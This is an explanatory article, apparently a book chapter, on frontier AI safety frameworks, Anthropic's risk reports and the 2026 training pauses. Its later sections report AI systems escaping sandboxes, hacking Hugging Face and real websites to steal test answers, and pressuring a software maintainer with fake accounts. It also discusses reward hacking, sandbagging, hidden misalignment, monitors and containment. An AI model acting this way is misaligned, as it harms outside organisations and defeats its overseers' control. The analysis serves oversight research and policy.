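OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without first naming a test result that would have stopped the release. Six months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards its models would need to their abilities. Such policies are generally called safety frameworks. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

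### How a safety framework works

A developer sets a capability threshold by naming an ability that would make a model dangerous, before any of its models has it. The developer also states which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model for the ability, much as OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer cannot proceed with it until the safeguards are in place.

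Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking and persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if it was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model that was still rated critical with them. The company's leaders made these decisions, and its board could overrule them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 promised a response plan when a model came close to a "critical capability level". If the safeguards were not ready, the company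 would pause work or take other precautions, which gave it more discretion than Anthropic had.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, points out that these frameworks were voluntary. The people who could stop a release worked for the company that wanted it, an arrangement similar to Brookhaven's in 1999.

A model's risk depends on more than its abilities, so whoever writes a threshold has to judge in advance that a model above it would be too dangerous without the required safeguards and safe enough with them.

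### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 included the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not define "significant" with a number.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold that the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards were enough. But it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stood in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply stricter safeguards to its next, most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and expected to need practice.

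That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It clearly outscored Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It also used tools better and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that had improved less, was released alongside it under ASL-2.

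None of this proved that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. But *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under this rule, a result as inconclusive as that of OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats might have required stricter safeguards.

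The rule also suited the difficulty of the tests. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A company that waited for a firm answer would either delay its releases or release the models it was least sure about with the weakest protection.

Outsiders could not fully check Anthropic's reasoning because the company withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

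### What the stricter safeguards did

Experts told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time and a lot of knowledge and skill, and often fails. The company therefore worried less about a model revealing single facts, such as the formula for sarin, than about one coaching someone through the whole process. To get this coaching, an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards.

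The main defence was a set of smaller language models, called classifiers, that monitored users' messages and Claude's replies and blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened. Anthropic described three kinds of request: forbidden, clearly harmless, and possibly legitimate but close to dangerous. It then generated examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

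Slower programs checked conversations afterwards, and Anthropic paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks. These efforts uncovered a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had found ways to fix them. Legitimate researchers could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

Other measures protected the weights against thieves, though not against states. Two people had to approve certain actions, and the company limited how fast data could leave its network. For example, if a model's weights filled a terabyte and the limit was 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, giving security staff time to notice.

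These measures used extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests. They also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the gap did not necessarily lead to harm. But although Anthropic had correctly followed its rule about when to add the safeguard, for eleven months it did not apply it everywhere. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons to "low", from "very low" in February.

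### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for the company's own safety work, and a system of regular risk reports, some with external review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

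Anthropic (2026) wrote that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless governments acted.

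A company's commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt its business, so a company that drops the commitment for that reason gives others little reason to trust its next one. If a careful company pauses alone, a less careful rival may release the same dangerous model a few months later, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

Many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some no longer put any value on AI companies' safety commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on the hazard analysis of Codex, told reporters that the policy had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing models, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. People had already used Claude to commit fraud and steal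 Mexican government data.

In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. He argued that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its own models are among the best, and that the new policy was necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict filters on biology.

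On 18 November, a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main complaint was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. A group this varied probably did not agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. The statement shows that the signatories distrust Anthropic, but it is not evidence of how dangerous its models are.

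Twelve days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, although it no longer had a rule for when it must do so.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic had begun to write risk reports before the policy changed. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a pilot report for the company, which concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluation group METR reviewed that report and, in March 2026, reviewed a similar one on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

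A threshold leads to a yes or a no, while a risk report is closer to a safety case, in which the company sets out evidence and argues that the overall risk is acceptable. The August 2026 report, 186 pages long, covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July. One was Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, previously the company's best model. Anthropic used Model 2 internally and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), did not plan to release it, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

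The longest argument concerns misalignment. By Anthropic's definition, a model is misaligned when it does something internally that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. The company feared that a misaligned model with wide access to an organisation's systems might deliberately tamper with them. It listed eight ways this could lead to catastrophe:

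- holding back effort on safety research
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- leaving hidden flaws in computer code
- corrupting the data that train later models
- copying its own weights to outside computers
- running unnoticed inside the company
- undermining other AI developers' research
- undermining government decisions

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lays out the structure of the argument. Anthropic divides naturally occurring misalignment into three forms. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it would show up in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in narrow ones. For each form,

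risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The total is the sum of the three results. Anthropic filled in the terms with words.

| Form of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not stated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
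| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

### The argument claim by claim

Claim 1 supports most of the others. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls its models "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the checks people use to watch them. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. These tests could miss strong covert abilities, because a model that had them might also recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation and accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

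Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic had seen models behave badly, but judged that they were trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing goals of their own. It admitted that it would be hard to detect a model doing deliberately weak work on safety research. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's misbehaviour during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a serious gap in a claim about known misalignment.

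Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four arguments:

1. Earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no sign of it, which makes it "unlikely".
2. When researchers trained models to be misaligned on purpose, the results were easy to notice, which makes it "somewhat unlikely" that a model is misaligned unnoticed. Anthropic had become less sure of this after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face.
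3. The training of these particular models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
4. Tests of the finished models make it "unlikely".

Anthropic gives no numbers for these words and no rule for combining them into "very unlikely". The four arguments are not independent, because a model with covert abilities could have hidden misalignment from several of these checks at once. If they were independent, together they could be much stronger than any one alone.

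The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to collider safety shows how much the estimated risk depends on what "unlikely" means in Claim 1. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000 if models lack covert abilities and 1 in 10 if they have them. If "unlikely" means 5 per cent, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6 per cent. If it means 20 per cent, the result is about 2.1 per cent. Both are ordinary uses of the word, and both give an overall chance far above 1 in 1,000.

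Claim 4, about misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, has similar support, but Anthropic expressed less confidence in it. Anthropic added that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe and was not yet capable enough to do so. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case it would behave well in every test.

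Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible damage, Anthropic reasoned that a misaligned model would probably make more than one attempt, that some attempts would happen where monitoring programs could detect them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitoring catches 10 per cent of attempts and a model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 88 per cent. But if the model acts only where it isn't monitored, the chance is zero however many attempts it makes.

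Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only from a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Under Claim 6, which is weaker, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed. Even that may be too optimistic, because people rarely prevent harm from a problem they don't know about.

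In Claim 7, Anthropic argues that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. This is hard to support with evidence, because a list cannot show what its writers failed to think of. The makers of MegaSyn, for example, had overlooked misuse. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that someone introduces on purpose is low, because it would be hard to hide and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that someone might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause a catastrophe by accident.

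Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but cautiously chose "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The argument therefore did not settle the rating, which the company raised to allow for doubts that its eight claims had not captured. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". None of these ratings was strictly defined, so neither he nor Anthropic could show that the other was wrong.

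### Outside reviewers and the revised thresholds

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not. Anthropic did include a review by Claude, which raised concerns. Such a review may catch errors, but it is not independent, because Claude is the model being assessed.

METR reviewed two parts of the report, but only after the report was published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but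 agreed that the risk was low.

METR received much more information for its review of the part on automated AI research, including extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had just rewritten the threshold for this risk to treat a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI helped with the research, as an early warning. Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its work but had not yet doubled the pace. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

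Two well-informed groups could not agree on whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, even though it includes a number. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, and gains on single tasks overstate the overall gain. If AI makes coding three times as fast, but coding takes up only a third of a researcher's time, the researcher's work as a whole becomes about 1.3 times as fast.

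Anthropic has another measure that is easier to interpret. It gives models problems that its staff had already solved and counts how often the models find the cause. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, but the company chose both the problems and that figure.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which now covers models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Such substitution is probably the main danger, but a model might help people develop these weapons in some other way without reaching the threshold.

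### Whether self-written thresholds constrain a developer

The Opus 4 decision is the best evidence that thresholds set in advance can change what a developer does. Anthropic had written the rule before the model existed, and when the test results were unclear, it added safeguards that no law required. Several other developers added similar safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons. Developers might have done this without frameworks, since a biological attack aided by their models would have been a disaster for them too, but Anthropic's rule gave its staff a reason to prepare the safeguards months in advance.

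Anthropic's revisions to its policy are less encouraging. It had issued eight versions by May 2026, four of them since February. A policy written in 2023 was bound to need some changes as knowledge grew, so the timing of revisions is a better guide than their number to whether a company is learning or making excuses. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The change may have been realistic, since insiders may be the hardest thieves to stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

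OpenAI also made its framework more flexible in 2025, adding that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a company from falling behind its rivals when its own restraint would not reduce the overall risk. But if every developer adopts one, the least careful developer can lead all the others to relax their safeguards.

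Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, thresholds mostly reflect managers' judgement and do little to constrain it. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with apparently good decisions about which models to release, but people outside the companies still have to trust that their judgement will stay good when more money is at stake.

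Publication imposes some discipline. Critics could accuse Anthropic of abandoning its promise, and METR could dispute the threshold for automated research, only because the company had put both in writing. Outsiders also grade developers against each other, and a poor grade can embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalised open models. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company also says there is a risk in a few firms deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

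### Numbers or words

Some researchers want AI developers to estimate risk as a number and compare it with a limit, as engineers do for pressure vessels, because words such as "low" can hide large differences. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, or about 0.1 per cent over ten years, while another might take it to mean 1 in 100 a year, or nearly 10 per cent over ten years. Many people would accept the first risk but not the second. With numbers, a government could also add up the risks from several developers, each of which might be acceptable alone.

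An error is also easier to find in a number than in a phrase like "somewhat unlikely". Adrian Kent could challenge the collider panel's reassurance because one of its models implied a figure.

The usual reply is that developers don't have the data. Engineers can estimate how often valves fail from records of past failures, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes. On automated research, the company wrote that the probabilities were "difficult to assess" and that its staff had not agreed on one. If a calculation multiplies three factors, and each could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be 1,000 times too high or too low. A manager under pressure could choose inputs that give the desired result and present it as science.

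In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered limits on risk more principled than limits on capability but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommended that companies state how much risk they would accept and use that figure to help set capability thresholds, but still base most decisions on capabilities. They also said that regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk.

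The lack of data is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide a release, but a weaker reason to publish no estimates, because anyone who calls a risk "low" must already have some range in mind. Anthropic could state that range for each of its eight claims, so readers could see which claims affect the total risk most. It could also predict things that happen often enough to count, such as how many serious rule violations its monitoring will find in the next six months. If those predictions proved accurate, they would be some evidence that its judgement of rarer events can be trusted.

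## The 2026 training pauses: assessing risk before and during training

Until 2026, developers assessed their models mainly to decide whether to release them, and with what safeguards. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 and GPT-4, and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4. In the summer of 2026, models that developers were still testing broke into other organisations' systems. Developers then began to assess the risks of training and testing as well, much as physicists had assessed the risks of a collider before switching it on.

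Much of the new risk comes from how developers now train models. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, it attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has to run commands on a computer to practise, so developers put it in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no uncontrolled connection to outside systems. If the grader checks only the final answer, it also rewards cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and training can make it more likely.

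### The incidents of July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with many of their usual safeguards off to see their full ability. From 8 July the models went beyond their test environment and entered parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test, and that nobody had told them to.

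OpenAI had missed earlier signs, which it described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May a team at the company saw a model use the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was, and the tests resumed once staff had fixed the immediate fault. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

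OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. By then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate is weak evidence that the programs would detect an unfamiliar problem.

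The test also encouraged cheating. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. A model that kept trying these tasks was unlikely to solve them honestly. An assessor could have noticed this beforehand without foreseeing how a model might get out.

In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test in which models could act on outside systems without escaping, because the institute had left internet access on. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

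OpenAI and the institute were both trying to find dangers before they could reach the public. Removing safeguards and supplying realistic tools makes such a test more informative, but also more dangerous to run. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software in customers' versions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The laboratory versions therefore needed closer supervision than the ones on sale, but they had less during these tests.

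### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted several kinds of work between July and October.

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Failures in staff use of a model for long tasks | Staff access to that model |
| From late July | The Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which the newest models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The same incident, and the abilities of a new model, Astra | RL training on the latest models meant for release |
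| Until 28 August | The same two concerns | Its largest planned RL run |
| Announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October | A model reached an outside service during training on 20 September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these halts. During everyday use of the model, staff saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. Staff use had served as a trial before release, but it also made staff the first people exposed to the failures.

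On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point, and this was its first pause over safety concerns.

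A threshold set in advance therefore seems to have affected training, as Anthropic's had affected the safeguards on Opus 4. It is hard to tell how much, because OpenAI also needed time to repair its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework while applying it. OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It restarted the largest run four days before confirming, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached the critical level.

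OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same test and put tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra did so in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced a known failure, but weaker evidence that Astra would not fail in a new way.

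The company now required monitoring of all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

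On 20 September a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI's first alarm had come 11 days after the models returned to the internet. The September model escaped even though OpenAI had already been penalising this behaviour in training. The company abandoned the run and planned a new one with more training against such escapes.

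OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) also reports that a kill switch failed.

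### Where safety cases come from

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) before training. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute began researching them the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks.

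A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones. For a training run, the broad claim might be that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the laboratory. The developer could argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that the sandbox would hold if it did, and that monitors would catch it in time if the sandbox failed. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

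Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model makes a serious attempt to escape during the run, a 5 per cent chance that the sandbox then fails, and a 10 per cent chance that the monitors miss it. If the failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000. But a model that makes a serious attempt may be unusually good at defeating both safeguards. If each then fails half the time, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. A developer who relies on having several safeguards therefore also has to argue that they won't fail together.

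### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

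The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a detailed summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The argument must cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** People and programs check the training data and graders, and look for tasks that reward cheating. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Staff build several layers of protection around the sandbox and keep trying to break them. They store tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in tests and in staff use.
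- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch as many known kinds of misconduct as possible. Every priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

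Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a dangerous run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of seeing the danger. They would stop the run 87.5 per cent of the time if any one of them could veto it, compared with 50 per cent if two had to object. If each reviewer also wrongly rejects one safe run in ten, individual vetoes would block 27 per cent of safe runs, compared with about 3 per cent if two had to object. The real reviewers are less independent, since they work for the same company and read the same documents.

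At OpenAI, the leader of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

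Under OpenAI's own rules, researchers must run experiments after a serious incident to find out which part of the training caused the behaviour. Employees can ask to see the original records. The company must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and, once the investigation is over, publish its findings and the changes it will make. These rules are separate from any legal duty to report incidents, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

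### The objections from safety engineering

Six months before the guidelines appeared, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without following the established practice. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers had mostly written about whether a finished model was safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

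OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism. They apply before a run continues and require the team to examine the data and graders that shape the model's behaviour. But RL comes after pretraining, so a team could begin its safety case only after the model has gained much of its ability. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards before they choose a model's design. They also oppose writing a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

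They also warn against "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. The dissenting report directly addresses this problem, provided its author has the time and knowledge to find faults and is not penalized for reporting them. Making safety part of performance reviews may also help. But in ordinary safety engineering, assessors also set an acceptable level of risk. Neither OpenAI's introduction to the guidelines nor Wallstreetcn's summary gives one, so two reviewers could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to veto the run.

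Another difficulty is specific to capable models. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers argue a machine is safe under stated conditions, and that they separate the system they control from its environment. Unlike a pressure vessel, which cannot leave its laboratory, a capable model may be able to change the conditions on which the argument for its safety depends.

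Something like this happened on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed no live internet access. The assumption was false, but because it was written down, staff could tell which part of the argument had failed and what they had to fix before resuming.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, even in theory. He expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgement, while commercial pressure pushes them towards approval. A company could then carry on much as before with a certificate of safety. He thinks governments should slow AI development now instead of waiting for risk assessment methods to mature, though he does not reject risk assessment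 itself.

His objection is strongest where a safety case is the only thing that can stop a company. An unanswered alert is enough to trigger OpenAI's automatic pauses, whether or not anyone finds the whole safety case convincing. But the pauses can only respond to behaviour that the monitors detect, and the guidelines call for monitors that catch known kinds of misconduct.

### Checks on models used inside the company

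Before July, OpenAI's formal assessments only partly covered internal use. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had released and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the concern was that they might get around human oversight. The model behind most of the July activity was for internal use only.

OpenAI published further rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

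When people are slow to respond, the automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds. Under the August rules, staff could spend half an hour deciding whether an alarm was real. A fast switch avoids that delay only if the monitoring system can use it without waiting for them.

Critics thought that OpenAI should have supervised its internal models properly from the start. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had run the July test without meaningful supervision, despite repeated warnings that such incidents were coming. OpenAI replied that it had invested heavily in monitoring, including for many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but accepted that this monitoring had not covered these tests.

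Mowshowitz also objects to relying on monitors to catch models that keep trying to escape as they get better at it. He thinks developers who patch each new failure without fixing its cause are "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI agrees that monitoring cannot replace good training, and wants future models to behave well enough never to set off its safeguards. An OpenAI employee known as roon had defended the earlier decision to withdraw the model for long tasks. He thought it was a good sign for safety that the company would go without a model that staff liked and that was speeding up their work.

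Some of the concern came from inside the industry. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem had proved more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. His account is second-hand, but more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies expressed concern directly by signing an open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow too fast for people to oversee. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such work, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

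OpenAI does have people with power over its managers. Zico Kolter, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the non-profit side is trying to do its job. Both requests concerned releases. The September guidelines also give the committee access to the safety cases for training, but company leaders hold the vetoes.

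Anthropic at first saw less need to pause. In August, Axios reports, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in that month's risk report, which assessed a model in internal use as well as public products. But Claude models had already broken into outside organisations during tests, the first in April. By late September, according to 北京商报, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen the settings of some RL environments and paused non-essential training.

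### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, but it followed five months of incidents and public criticism, and outside pressure probably contributed. Smaller-scale research continued.

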